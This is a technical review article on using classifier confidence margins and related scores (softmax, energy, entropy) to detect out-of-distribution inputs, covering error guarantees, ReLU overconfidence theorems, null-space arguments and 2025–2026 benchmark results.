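# Classifier margins as a test for outliers under distribution shift, and what they can guarantee about error

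## What margins, outliers and error guarantees are

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes, and it picks a class from that list whatever the input is. If it was trained on photographs of cats and dogs, it will label a photograph of an aeroplane "cat" or "dog", and the label alone gives no sign that it is wrong. But the classifier also computes a numerical score for each class, and these scores might indicate a problem, for instance if the two are almost equal. A family of methods therefore uses a small gap between the top two scores as a reason to flag the input as unlike the training data or to withhold the prediction.

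The example comes from *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025), which uses it to show how the hope can fail. If the aeroplane happens to have features that separate cats from dogs, the classifier may label it with high confidence. The classifier was trained to tell the two animals apart, which did not require learning what distinguishes both from everything else. So it is an open question how much the scores can reveal about an unfamiliar input, and whether anyone can derive a guarantee from them about how often the classifier will be wrong.

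The source is the distribution that supplied the classifier's training data, and the target is the distribution of the inputs it receives in use. An outlier is a target point that the source would never, or almost never, produce. Several research fields study such points under different names, including anomaly detection, novelty detection, open-set recognition and out-of-distribution detection. In *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) criticize these fields for working on much the same problem without drawing on one another's work.

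### From logits to scores

Most modern classifiers are neural networks whose last layer produces one raw number per class, called a logit. The classifier predicts the class with the highest logit. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The largest of these probabilities is called the maximum softmax probability. The confidence margin, or simply the margin, is the highest logit minus the second highest.

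If a classifier gives three classes the logits (4, 3, 0), the margin is 1 and the maximum softmax probability is e⁴/(e⁴ + e³ + e⁰), which is 1/(1 + e⁻¹ + e⁻⁴), or about 0.72. If the largest logit stays at 4 but the other two are both 1, the margin is 3 and the maximum softmax probability is 1/(1 + 2e⁻³), or about 0.91.

With two classes the two scores carry the same information. If the margin is m, the maximum softmax probability is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ), which rises whenever m rises, so every threshold on one score corresponds to a threshold on the other. For the cat-dog classifier it therefore makes no difference which one an engineer uses. From three classes on it does, because the probability depends on the winner's lead over every other class and the margin only on its lead over the runner-up. Logits of (4, 2.8, 2.8) have a slightly wider margin than (4, 3, 0), yet a lower probability, since two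 strong rivals each take a share. (Multiplying all the logits by a constant can also reorder inputs by softmax score, though never by margin.)

The margin also determines the ratio of the top two softmax probabilities. They share a denominator, which cancels when the first is divided by the second, so a margin of m gives a ratio of eᵐ. With a margin of 1, the network gives the top class about 2.7 times the probability of the runner-up, and with a margin of 3, about 20 times. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026), which deals with ranked candidates in rare-disease diagnosis, relies on this cancellation to remove from the margin anything that raises or lowers all the scores of a case by the same amount. The paper adds that this is algebra, and that only measurement can show whether the resulting score is any good.

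Low logits across all classes could be a sign of an unfamiliar input, but neither the margin nor the softmax reflects the logits' overall level. The energy score does. It is minus the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) proposed it in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* because training pushes energy down on source data, so high energy should mark outliers. In their example, an image from the classifier's own source and an image of a house number from an unrelated collection have maximum softmax probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99. Their energies are −11.19 and −7.11, a much clearer gap. Another common score is the entropy of the softmax probabilities, minus the sum of p log p over the classes, which is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when the classes share it equally.

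| Logits | Margin | Maximum softmax probability | Entropy | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 3, 0) | 1 | 0.72 | 0.64 | −4.33 |
| (4, 2.8, 2.8) | 1.2 | 0.62 | 0.92 | −4.47 |
| (4, 1, 1) | 3 | 0.91 | 0.37 | −4.09 |

The energy score ranks these three inputs in the opposite order from the softmax. It ranks (4, 2.8, 2.8) as the most familiar because its logits are high overall, and (4, 1, 1) as the least familiar, even though it has the clearest winner.

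The geometric margin corrects for differences in the size of the classes' weights. In the last layer, each logit is a weighted sum of the network's internal features plus a constant, so a class can get a large logit partly because its weights are large. Dividing each logit by the length of its class's weight vector gives a signed distance from that class's boundary plane in feature space. The geometric margin is the largest such distance minus the second largest. Both margins come from support vector machines, an older kind of classifier, and *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (Liang, Peng and Sun, 2024) applied them to deep networks. The two margins can rank different classes first. For example, if the logits are 4, 3 and 0 and their weight vectors have lengths 2, 1 and 1, the distances are 2, 3 and 0, so the first class has the largest logit but the second has the largest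 distance.

### Three kinds of target point

Not every error on the target involves an outlier. Some target points are source-like, such as ordinary cats and dogs, and the classifier gets a few of these wrong, just as it did in testing. Others are covariate-shifted, meaning that the input looks different from source inputs but its true class is on the classifier's list. Examples are a cartoon cat or a dog in thick fog, which the classifier may still get right. The aeroplane is a new-class point, an outlier whose true class is not on the list, so every possible prediction is wrong. Liang and colleagues sort errors into these three kinds and point out that research had mostly treated them separately, although a classifier in use can face all three at once.

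Papers name these shifts differently. Liang and colleagues call new-class points "label-shifted", whereas *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) calls the appearance of new classes semantic shift and associates label shift with changes such as those in class proportions. That paper also gives the usual strict definition of covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs changes but the probability of each label given the input does not. Because this definition concerns whole distributions, a shift need not produce any outliers. If one in a hundred source photographs shows an animal at night and half the target photographs do, the inputs have shifted considerably, but every night photograph is still of a kind the source produces. A strange-looking input does not prove a shift either, since any source has its own rare cases.

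### Did the point come from elsewhere, and is the prediction wrong?

A low score may be used to judge whether a point came from outside the source distribution or whether the prediction is wrong. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, define these as separate problems before trying one score on both. Both are true of the aeroplane, which is probably why the two questions are easy to confuse. But the answers can differ. A foggy dog comes from outside the source distribution even when the classifier correctly calls it a dog, and the classifier can also mistake an ordinary cat from the source for a dog.

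The usual measure of how well a score separates source points from outliers is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen source point scores higher than a randomly chosen outlier. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If three source points have margins 5, 4 and 2 and two outliers have margins 3 and 1, the source point has the larger margin in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. A companion measure, FPR@95, is the share of outliers that pass when the threshold is set so that 95% of source points pass.

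For wrong predictions, the setting is a selective classifier, which may abstain, usually when its score falls below a threshold. Coverage is the share of points on which it gives a prediction, and selective risk is the error rate on those points. Raising the threshold normally reduces coverage and, if the score is useful, also lowers the risk. The risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage for every threshold.

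Suppose a target batch holds 800 cats and dogs from the source and 200 aeroplanes. The threshold accepts 95% of the animals, which is 760, and the FPR@95 is 30%, so it also accepts 60 aeroplanes. Coverage is therefore 82%. If the classifier mislabels 38 of the accepted animals, it makes 98 errors on the 820 accepted points, counting the aeroplanes, for a selective risk of 12%. If the batch instead held 980 animals and 20 aeroplanes, with the same acceptance and mislabelling rates, the selective risk would fall to 5.6%. AUROC and FPR@95 would stay the same, because neither depends on how common outliers are.

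A better outlier detector is not always a better selective classifier. Liang and colleagues took an image classifier with over 88% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand classes, and mixed the ImageNet test images with photographs from outside those classes. They compared the margin with ViM, a score that measures how far an input's features stray from the main directions of variation in the training data. ViM was much better at detecting outliers, with an AUROC of 0.944 against 0.765 and an FPR@95 of 0.279 against 0.816. Yet as the threshold rose and more points were rejected, the selective risk went up under ViM and down under the margin. ViM separated the outliers from the source images but did poorly at separating the classifier's correct answers on source images from its mistakes, so a strict threshold rejected many correct predictions.

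The two questions have merged for a practical reason. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) observes that many of the scores used to decide when a classifier should abstain are outlier scores or are derived from them. The older literature on rejection separated two related ideas. In *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) distinguish ambiguity rejection, where the model cannot recover the right label in some region of the inputs (for example, because classes overlap), from novelty rejection, where the input is too unlike the training data. A low margin is direct evidence of ambiguity but at best indirect evidence of novelty. In a classifier that separates cats from dogs, a cat that looks rather like a dog can have the same margin as an aeroplane that looks like neither. Li and colleagues argue that detectors built on a classifier's outputs answer the wrong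 question altogether.

### Three guarantees

An error guarantee is an upper bound on an error rate that holds with a stated probability under stated assumptions, whereas a measured error rate describes the data it was measured on. Stating a guarantee starts with specifying which error rate it bounds.

In the batch with 200 aeroplanes, suppose the classifier also mislabels 22 of the 40 animals that the threshold rejects. If it had to answer every time, it would be wrong on 260 of 1,000 points, an error of 26% over the whole target. The error among accepted points is 12%, and the threshold misses 30% of the outliers. A guarantee could bound any of these three rates, and its usefulness would depend on which one it bounds.

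Under a guarantee on the whole target, the classifier cannot abstain, so its error is at least the share of points that come from new classes. If one in five target images shows an aeroplane, a classifier of cats and dogs has at least 20% error, however wide its margins.

Selective classification usually aims to bound the error among accepted points. In Geifman and El-Yaniv's *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), the user sets a target risk and a small probability of failure. The method then uses labelled data to choose which points to accept, so that the selective risk stays within the target except with that probability. Among the choices that qualify, the best has the highest coverage. According to the summary in *ShiftGuard* (2026), Geifman and El-Yaniv rank inputs by softmax confidence and get the bound from a binomial confidence interval, the standard way to bound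 a true error rate from a count of errors. A calibration set is labelled data kept out of training and used to choose a threshold. In *Classification with Reject Option* (2025), Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues use conformal prediction to derive error rates for accepted predictions. Conformal prediction assumes that the examples are exchangeable, meaning that any ordering of them is equally probable. This assumption fails when, for example, a run of cats and dogs is followed by a batch of aeroplanes.

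A limit on the share of outliers missed has to hold for outliers as a group, and data on cats and dogs alone are not enough to predict what scores aeroplanes will get. Even with such a limit, one cannot bound the error among accepted points without knowing how common outliers are. A limit on that error is also weak evidence about the share of outliers missed. If at most 5% of accepted predictions are wrong, then at most 5% of accepted points are aeroplanes. But if aeroplanes make up only 1% of the target, the classifier can accept all of them and stay within the 5% limit.

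By itself, a wide margin guarantees only that a prediction is stable under small changes to the input. This guarantee is sometimes called a certificate. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) sets out the reasoning. If changing the input by a distance d can change the difference between any two logits by at most L times d, then a prediction with a margin above L times d keeps its label under every change of that size. This holds with certainty and needs no assumption about where the data come from. A stable prediction can still be wrong, however. If a classifier labels a picture of an aeroplane as a cat by a wide margin, it will still label it as a cat when the picture is slightly blurred.

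### Rejection by score before deep learning and after

The idea of letting a classifier abstain, or reject an input, predates the networks that now use it. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, treated reading badly printed characters as a problem in statistical decision theory and looked for the system with the fewest errors at a given rejection rate. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the optimum rejection rule and the general relation between errors and rejections. Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, restated the rule, which rejects an input when the probability of its most likely class, given the input, is below a threshold that depends on the relative losses assigned to an error and a rejection.

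Suppose an error incurs a loss of 1 and a rejection a loss of c. If the most likely class has probability p, predicting it has an expected loss of 1 − p, so abstaining is better when 1 − p exceeds c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through the case c = 0.2, in which one should predict only when p is above 0.8. For two classes, that corresponds to a margin of ln 4, about 1.39, provided the softmax probabilities are the true ones. They cannot be for the aeroplane, because its true probabilities of "cat" and "dog" are both zero, while the outputs of a softmax over those two classes always add up to one.

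In 1989, Le Cun, Boser and colleagues at AT&T Bell Laboratories used the gap between the top two scores to help decide when a postal code reader should reject a digit. Their network, described in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, had ten output units, one per digit. It accepted a digit only if the most active unit was above one threshold, the runner-up was below another, and the difference between them was above a third. Without rejection, the error rate on the test set was 3.4%. To reduce it to 1%, the network had to reject 5.7% of the test digits, or 9% when only handwritten digits were counted. These figures are measurements, not guarantees, and they are optimistic because the group set the thresholds on the test set, as the paper reports. The paper also shows some oddly drawn digits, quite unlike the training data, that the network read correctly.

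Hendrycks and Gimpel set the modern baseline for detecting errors and outliers by testing the maximum softmax probability on images, text and speech. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, it separated correct from incorrect predictions with an AUROC of 0.93, and test images from photographs of unrelated scenes with an AUROC of 0.95. It did much worse when the outliers resembled the source data. For a network that labels parts of speech in newspaper text, it barely separated weblog text from newspaper text, with an AUROC of 0.61. They also tested a classifier of handwritten digits on random noise. Its maximum softmax probability on the noise averaged 91%, but most real digits scored higher still, so the AUROC was 0.90.

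## Mathematical analysis of confidence away from the source data

The margin measures how far an input lies from the boundary between two classes, and an outlier can lie anywhere relative to that boundary. In the simplest case, a linear classifier with two classes, the logits are w₁·x + b₁ and w₂·x + b₂, and the margin is the absolute difference between them, |(w₁ − w₂)·x + (b₁ − b₂)|. This equals the distance from x to the boundary times the length of w₁ − w₂. The formula does not include the distance from x to the training data.

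Suppose the inputs have two coordinates and the gap is 2x₁, so the boundary is the vertical axis. Cats cluster around (3, 0) and dogs around (−3, 0), with margins of about 6. An outlier at (0, 100) has a margin of 0 and one at (100, 0) has a margin of 200, although both are roughly a hundred units from the nearest cat or dog. An outlier at (3, 100) has a margin of 6, the same as a typical cat. A low margin therefore identifies outliers near the boundary but misses those that lie beyond a class or off to one side of it.

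The points with a margin below 1 form a strip one unit wide. In a square of side 10 around the origin, the strip covers 10% of the area, and in a square of side 1,000 it covers 0.1%. If outliers were spread evenly over a large region, a margin threshold would catch almost none of them. The threshold can work only if real outliers tend to lie near the boundary, and in a neural network that depends on how the earlier layers transform them.

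### ReLU networks far from the data

Many networks use the ReLU function, max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that, under one mild condition, such a network becomes arbitrarily confident far enough from the data in almost any direction.

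The proof starts from the fact that each hidden unit is either on or off for a given input. As long as the pattern of on and off units stays the same, the network only multiplies by fixed matrices and adds fixed vectors, so its logits are an affine function of the input (a linear function plus a constant). N hidden units have at most 2ᴺ patterns, so the input space divides into finitely many convex regions, and the network is affine on each. Convolutions, residual connections and pooling preserve this property, so the theorem covers many image classifiers.

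As a number t grows, the scaled input tx moves along a ray from the origin. The ray cannot return to a convex region after leaving it. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray eventually enters one that it never leaves.

In that last region, the logit of class k is t(vₖ·x) + aₖ, where vₖ is the k-th row of the region's matrix and aₖ is a constant. If class 1 has the largest vₖ·x, its lead over any other class k is t(v₁ − vₖ)·x + a₁ − aₖ, which grows linearly with t. The maximum softmax probability is 1/(1 + the sum of e^(−lead) over the other classes), so it tends to 1 as t grows.

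This last step would fail if two classes tied for the largest vₖ·x, because the margin between them would then stay constant. The theorem therefore assumes that no region's matrix has two identical rows, so ties can occur only in a set of directions with zero volume. Hein and colleagues consider this a very weak condition and find it hard to imagine a normally trained network violating it. If one did, the guarantee would be lost only in the region where the violation occurred.

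For example, suppose a ray enters its last region at t = 2, and from there on the three logits are 0.5t, 0.3t + 1 and −0.2t.

| t | Logits | Margin | Maximum softmax probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | (1, 1.6, −0.4) | 0.6 | 0.59 |
| 5 | (2.5, 2.5, −1) | 0 | 0.49 |
| 10 | (5, 4, −2) | 1 | 0.73 |
| 30 | (15, 10, −6) | 5 | 0.993 |

The margin first shrinks to zero at t = 5, where the prediction switches from the second class to the first, and then grows without limit as 0.2t − 1. Judged by the margin, an outlier at t = 5 therefore looks suspicious, but one at t = 30 does not.

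Temperature scaling, a standard way to make a network less confident, divides all the logits by a constant T before the softmax. With T = 10, the margin in the example becomes (0.2t − 1)/10, which still grows without limit and reaches 5 at t = 255 instead of t = 30. A fixed rejection threshold fails for the same reason, since the margin along almost every ray eventually exceeds it.

Hein and colleagues measured the smallest factor by which an image of random noise had to be multiplied for a network to reach 99.9% confidence. The median was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for photographs of house numbers. Training networks to give low confidence on noise raised the CIFAR-10 median to 45.3 but, as the theorem predicts, could not eliminate high confidence far from the data.

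The theorem requires an unbounded input space, but pixel values lie between 0 and 1, and most of the multiplied noise images fall outside that range. When Hein and colleagues clipped these images to the range, the ordinary networks still gave more than 95% confidence on at least 98.7% of them. The theorem does not imply this experimental result. The clipped images are also unusual. For example, multiplying by 8 and then clipping makes every pixel above an eighth of full brightness fully bright.

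The proof also does not automatically carry over to the smooth activation functions of many newer networks. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements of a network that uses GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. The network diverged on both sides, even though a single GELU unit grows linearly on one side and flattens to zero on the other.

### Radial basis function networks

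Some classifiers have low confidence far from the training data. Hein and colleagues prove this for radial basis function networks, an older design in which each training point contributes to the logits according to its distance from the input. The logit of class k is the sum over training points xₗ of cₖₗ e^(−γ‖x − xₗ‖²), where cₖₗ is a learned weight and γ controls how quickly a training point's influence fades with distance. Far from all the training points, every term is close to zero, so the logits are nearly equal and the softmax gives each of the K classes a probability of about 1/K.

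The theorem also gives a distance at which this happens. Let r be the distance from x to the nearest training point. For each pair of classes, add up the absolute differences between their weights over all training points, and let α be the largest such total. If

r² ≥ (1/γ) ln(α / ln(1 + Kε)),

then every class has a probability within ε of 1/K. Take γ = 1, α = 10, ten classes and ε = 0.01. Then ln(1 + Kε) is ln 1.1, about 0.095, and α divided by this is about 105. The logarithm of 105 is about 4.65, so r must be at least 2.2. Beyond that distance every probability lies between 0.09 and 0.11, and the margin is at most 0.095. Even with α = 1,000 the distance is only about 3.0.

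In this kind of network, every input far enough from the source data must have a small margin. If an image of a dog in fog is more than 2.2 units from all the training images, it therefore gets the same near-uniform output as an image of an aeroplane.

### Architectures with provably limited confidence

Hein and colleagues called obtaining a similar result for neural networks a very important open problem. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024) give one answer in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*. They add an extra class that dominates far from the data. Its logit is a positively weighted sum of the squared features instead of the features themselves. When the features grow, their squares grow faster, so the probability of an original class can never tend to 1 in any network. For ReLU networks, under a condition like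 the one on identical rows, they prove that the extra class has the highest probability far enough from the data in almost every direction.

The extra class may not win until the feature values are very large. Suppose there is a single feature of size t, the leading original class has the logit 5t, and the extra class has the logit 0.1t² − 10. At t = 20, the original class still leads by 100 to 30, and the extra class overtakes it only at about t = 52. The proof guarantees nothing before that point, which is one reason Rashid and colleagues also train the extra class on examples of outliers. The warning comes from the extra class winning rather than from a small margin, since the margin is small only around the crossover and is large again beyond it.

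A second approach treats the weights as uncertain. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020) puts a Gaussian distribution over the last layer's weights. For two classes, this amounts to dividing the logit gap by a term that reflects the gap's uncertainty. Far from the data, both grow linearly with distance t, so their ratio approaches a constant. If the gap grows as 0.2t and the divisor as 0.1t, the ratio tends to 2 and the confidence to 0.88. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020) points out that the limiting confidence is below 1 but need not be the ideal one half, and proposes adding infinitely many features to correct it.

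Another approach is to estimate how densely the training data fill the feature space, instead of using the logits. *PRESCRIBE* (2025), which predicts how single cells respond to interventions, restates a theorem about such density estimates. If the rows of each region's matrix are linearly independent and the density function has bounded derivatives, the density at the network's output tends to zero along almost every ray. Linear independence is a stronger condition than Hein and colleagues' condition, since the rows (1, 0) and (2, 0) are different but not independent.

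Some networks have bounded confidence without any special design. Rashid and colleagues note that layer normalization, which rescales the features of each input separately, keeps the logits bounded, so confidence cannot tend to 1. Batch normalization, which rescales by statistics from the training data, does not bound the logits. A bound can still be too loose to help. If the margin between two classes can reach 20, the confidence can reach 0.999999998.

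### Feature changes that leave the margin unchanged

A different argument concerns only the last layer and does not depend on inputs being far from the source data. That layer computes the logits as Wh + b, where h is the vector of features, W the matrix of class weights and b a vector of constants. If a change δ in the features lies in the null space of W, meaning that Wδ = 0, then W(h + δ) + b = Wh + b. The logits, and therefore the margin, softmax, entropy and energy, stay the same however large δ is.

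Suppose a network has three features, with the cat logit equal to the first and the dog logit equal to the second. A cat with features (3, 1, 0) and an aeroplane with features (3, 1, 50) both have logits of 3 and 1, so no score computed from the logits can separate them. Comparing the features would separate them, because the third feature differs by 50.

Such changes must exist whenever there are more features than classes. *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zöngür, Hesse and Roth, 2025) gives the example of ResNet-50, an image network with 2,048 features and 1,000 classes, so its null space has at least 1,048 dimensions. The paper also identifies a direction that raises all the logits equally, which changes the energy but not the margin. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) reports that this overall level of the logits separated source images from outliers almost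 perfectly on a collection of bird photographs.

*A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) extends the argument to networks that have no null space. Its example is the image network ViT-B/16, which has 768 features and 1,000 classes. The maximum softmax probability is a single number, so at any given input it rises fastest in one direction of feature space. A small step at right angles to that direction, in any of the remaining 767 dimensions, hardly changes the probability. A step at right angles to w₁ − w₂ does not change the margin at all, as long as the same two classes stay on top.

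The figure of 767 is less serious than it sounds, because any smooth score that reduces the features to one number, including a distance to the training data, has the same property. The important question is whether outliers differ from source points in the directions that the score leaves out. Shin and Kim say that their statement is local and gives only a necessary condition for a useful second signal.

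Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, state conditions under which the scores of source points and outliers must be close. They study classifiers trained on a single kind of image, such as satellite photographs or tissue slides. Training gives such a network no reason to keep features that all its classes share, so the features collapse into a small subspace that separates the classes. The proposition makes three assumptions:

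- Features have little energy outside the class subspace: their average squared length there is at most τ².
- Inside the class subspace, outliers lie within ε of source points.
- The last layer magnifies anything outside the class subspace by at most a small factor η.

The distance between the two distributions of scores is then at most ‖W‖ε + Lητ. Here the distance is the smallest average amount the scores must move to turn one distribution into the other, ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which the last layer can stretch a vector, and L is at most 1 for the energy and 2 for the softmax score. With ‖W‖ = 1, ε = η = 0.05 and τ = 0.5, the bound for the softmax score is 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10. A similar argument works for the margin, which changes by at most √2 times the length of a change in the logits.

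Detection can be good even when scores are close. If every source point scored 0.99 and every outlier 0.95, the distance would be 0.04 and the AUROC would be 1. Yang and colleagues describe their bounds as diagnostic and do not claim they are tight.

They tested the idea on eight datasets, six of which showed severe collapse. Thresholding a ResNet-50's softmax score to catch 95% of outliers from other kinds of images also flagged 51% of source images on average. With the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far features lie from the class means relative to their usual spread, the figure was 26%. The theory predicts that distances fail too, but in nearly every run the outliers had more energy outside the class subspace than source points did, and this apparently helped the distance detect them. For unfamiliar classes of the same kind of image, the two scores did almost equally badly, flagging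 73% and 70% of source images.

Logits can still be useful when the null space is large. Peng, Chen and Gu (2026), in *Is Complex Training Necessary for Long-Tailed OOD Detection?*, studied classifiers trained on many examples of some classes and few of others. They found considerable variation in the null space, often more for the rare classes, but state that this does not show that classifier scores are weak. In some of their tests, the energy score outperformed their feature-based detector.

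Moving into the null space can also make an outlier easier to detect. If its features lie entirely in the null space, the logits equal the constants b and the margin is usually small. *GEODE* (Abrahao, 2026) tested a training method that deliberately pushes outliers into the null space, and the softmax score then reached an AUROC of 0.94. The null space hides an outlier only when the rest of its features resemble those of a known class, as with the aeroplane at (3, 1, 50).

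Several detectors therefore combine the logits with information in the features that the logits leave out. *ViM* (2022), which introduced the score that Liang and colleagues compared with the margin, adds its measure of stray features to the softmax as an extra logit. *CORE* (Yang, Kim and Bahk, 2026) removes the part of the features that points along the predicted class's weight vector and checks whether the remainder points in the direction typical of that class. An image of an aeroplane that produces the logits of a cat could fail this check.

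### Why realistic outliers often have smaller margins

The ReLU theorem shows that confident points exist along almost every ray, but not how far out they are or how often they occur. A photograph of an unfamiliar object is usually no brighter than one of a familiar object, so it does not lie far out along a ray. Hein and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR-10 network averaged 0.95 confidence on its test images and between 0.74 and 0.80 on four other image collections.

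In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found across eight datasets that a network's outputs moved closer to a constant as its inputs differed more from the training data. This constant was often close to the best prediction one could make without looking at the input, which for a classifier means the class proportions in the training data. In the networks they examined, unfamiliar inputs produced features that lined up less well with the weight matrices, so the signal shrank from layer to layer until the network's built-in constants dominated the output.

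If the training classes are equally common, the constant output has a margin of zero, which is why a low margin can indicate an outlier. If the classes are unequal, this margin may not be low. For example, if 90% of the training images show cats, the constant output has a margin of ln 9, about 2.2, in favour of "cat".

Kang and colleagues prove part of this for a simplified case, deep ReLU networks without bias terms, trained on two classes with inputs of length at most 1. Training drives each layer's weight matrix towards having a single dominant direction. If the features of outliers have little component in that direction in any one layer, the final output is small. That the features of real outliers tend to have this property is a hypothesis. The result does not contradict the theorem of Hein and colleagues, because the limit on input length excludes the distant points where confidence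 tends to 1. Kang and colleagues also found exceptions, such as inputs designed to fool the network, and they do not claim to know when the pattern will hold.

Abrahao's measurements on a CIFAR-10 network fit this account. Photographs from similar but unfamiliar classes had features about 0.84 times as long as those of source images, and less closely aligned with the nearest class average (a cosine of 0.72, against 0.96 for source images). The shorter length alone would shrink the margin in proportion, leaving aside the constants. The outliers' features still had 95% of their length in the subspace that the source features occupy, so they had hardly moved into new directions.

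Some real inputs do move far along a ray. *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (2026) considers a network that predicts a patient's disease score from a brain scan and the time elapsed. Only the time grows, but the ReLU theorem still applies because one can absorb the fixed scan into the first layer's constants. The paper reports that predictions already reach their limiting behaviour a few years beyond the observations supplied to the model.

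For most outliers, the main problem may be that different inputs can produce nearly the same last-layer features, rather than that confidence grows along a ray. *Noise reduction in BERT NER models for clinical entity extraction* (2026) reports that Pearce and colleagues concluded in 2021 that this overlap matters more than overconfidence far from the data. If an aeroplane image has the same features as a cat image, it also has the same margin, so a margin test will accept it even when the architecture has provably low confidence far from the data.

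## Benchmark experiments on separating outliers from source data

Experiments can measure how often real outliers have small margins. In the standard test, researchers train a classifier on a source dataset, then compute a score for every image in its test set and in a second dataset with different classes. If the score works, the two groups of scores hardly overlap. Researchers usually report AUROC and FPR@95. Neither metric depends on whether the classifier labels the source images correctly, which is why *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* (2024) strongly discourages relying on AUROC for systems that must both classify source images and detect outliers.

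OpenOOD is a public collection of datasets and code that specifies which datasets serve as source data and which as outliers, so that different groups can compare results. In *AOE*, Wan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) follow version 1.5 and use three source datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, which is similar but has a hundred classes, and ImageNet-200, which has 200 of ImageNet's thousand classes. For CIFAR-10, the near outliers come from CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, two other collections of small photographs. The far outliers are handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes.

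Near outliers resemble the source classes in meaning or appearance, and far outliers differ more, as Genç et al. (2026) explain in *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification*. Wan and colleagues associate near outliers with semantic shift and far outliers with stronger covariate shift, but Zhan, Zhou and Shen (2026), in *Generative Cross-Entropy*, reverse these associations. Both kinds are new-class points, since a CIFAR-10 classifier has no label for a house number or for a CIFAR-100 rose. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) adds a third group, extreme outliers, which are still difficult for some detectors even though people often assume they are the easiest to detect.

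Near outliers are probably the more realistic test. Dietterich (2021) objected in lecture slides that experiments across datasets rarely match a real use, because a postal code reader is unlikely to receive pictures of clothing. A new category of the same general kind is much more likely. For example, a system trained on 54 classes of small animals collected from streams could easily receive an animal from another class. Near tests are also easier to spoil. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a leak that occurs when experimenters name one of the training classes as the "outlier" after training. The detector has already been fitted to that class, so its result may be a poor measure of how well it detects real outliers.

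### What each score changes

Benchmarks seldom include the margin, and the closest standard score is the maximum softmax probability. With K classes and a margin of m, this probability is at most 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ) and at least 1/(1 + (K − 1)e⁻ᵐ), which it reaches if all the losing classes tie. At a margin of 5, it lies between 0.943 and 0.993 with the ten classes of CIFAR-10, but it can be as low as 0.13 with the thousand classes of ImageNet. Results for the softmax score should therefore be a reasonable guide to the margin on CIFAR-10 and a less reliable one on ImageNet.

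ODIN, a detector from 2018, changes the softmax score in two ways. It first divides all the logits by a large temperature T, often 1,000. It then uses the gradient to shift every pixel by a small fixed amount in the direction that raises the maximum softmax probability, and runs the network again. The maximum probability on this second run is the score. The shift is meant to raise the scores of source images more than those of outliers.

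Dividing the logits by a temperature T can change how inputs rank by maximum softmax probability, but not how they rank by margin. When T is large, the maximum softmax probability for K classes is approximately 1/K + (z₁ − z̄)/(KT), where z₁ is the highest logit and z̄ is the average of all the logits. The score then depends on how far the highest logit is above the average, so a high second logit lowers it much less. For example, at T = 1, logits of (10, 9.5, 0) give a maximum probability of 0.62 and logits of (2, 0, 0) give 0.79. At T = 1,000 the order reverses, with 0.3345 for the first input and 0.3338 for the second.

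The maximum logit score omits the softmax normalization. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) recommend it in *Open-Set Recognition* because the softmax discards the overall size of the logits. For example, logits of (14, 13, 10) and (4, 3, 0) have the same margin and the same softmax probabilities, but their maximum logits are 14 and 4.

The energy score is closely related to the maximum logit z₁. If p is the maximum softmax probability, the negative energy equals z₁ + ln(1/p). For a confident prediction, the second term is close to zero (0.01 at p = 0.99), so the negative energy nearly equals the maximum logit. For an unsure prediction, the term grows, up to ln K, and makes the input look more familiar. The energy score can therefore detect outliers only if their logits are low enough overall to outweigh this term.

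### Results from 2025 and 2026

Wan and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, for 100 epochs on each source and averaged the results over several runs with different random initializations. The results for the two unmodified scores follow.

| Source | Score | Near AUROC | Near FPR@95 | Far AUROC | Far FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Softmax | 0.880 | 48% | 0.907 | 32% |
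| CIFAR-10 | Energy | 0.876 | 61% | 0.912 | 42% |
| CIFAR-100 | Softmax | 0.803 | 55% | 0.778 | 59% |
| CIFAR-100 | Energy | 0.809 | 56% | 0.798 | 57% |
| ImageNet-200 | Softmax | 0.833 | 55% | 0.901 | 35% |
| ImageNet-200 | Energy | 0.825 | 60% | 0.909 | 35% |

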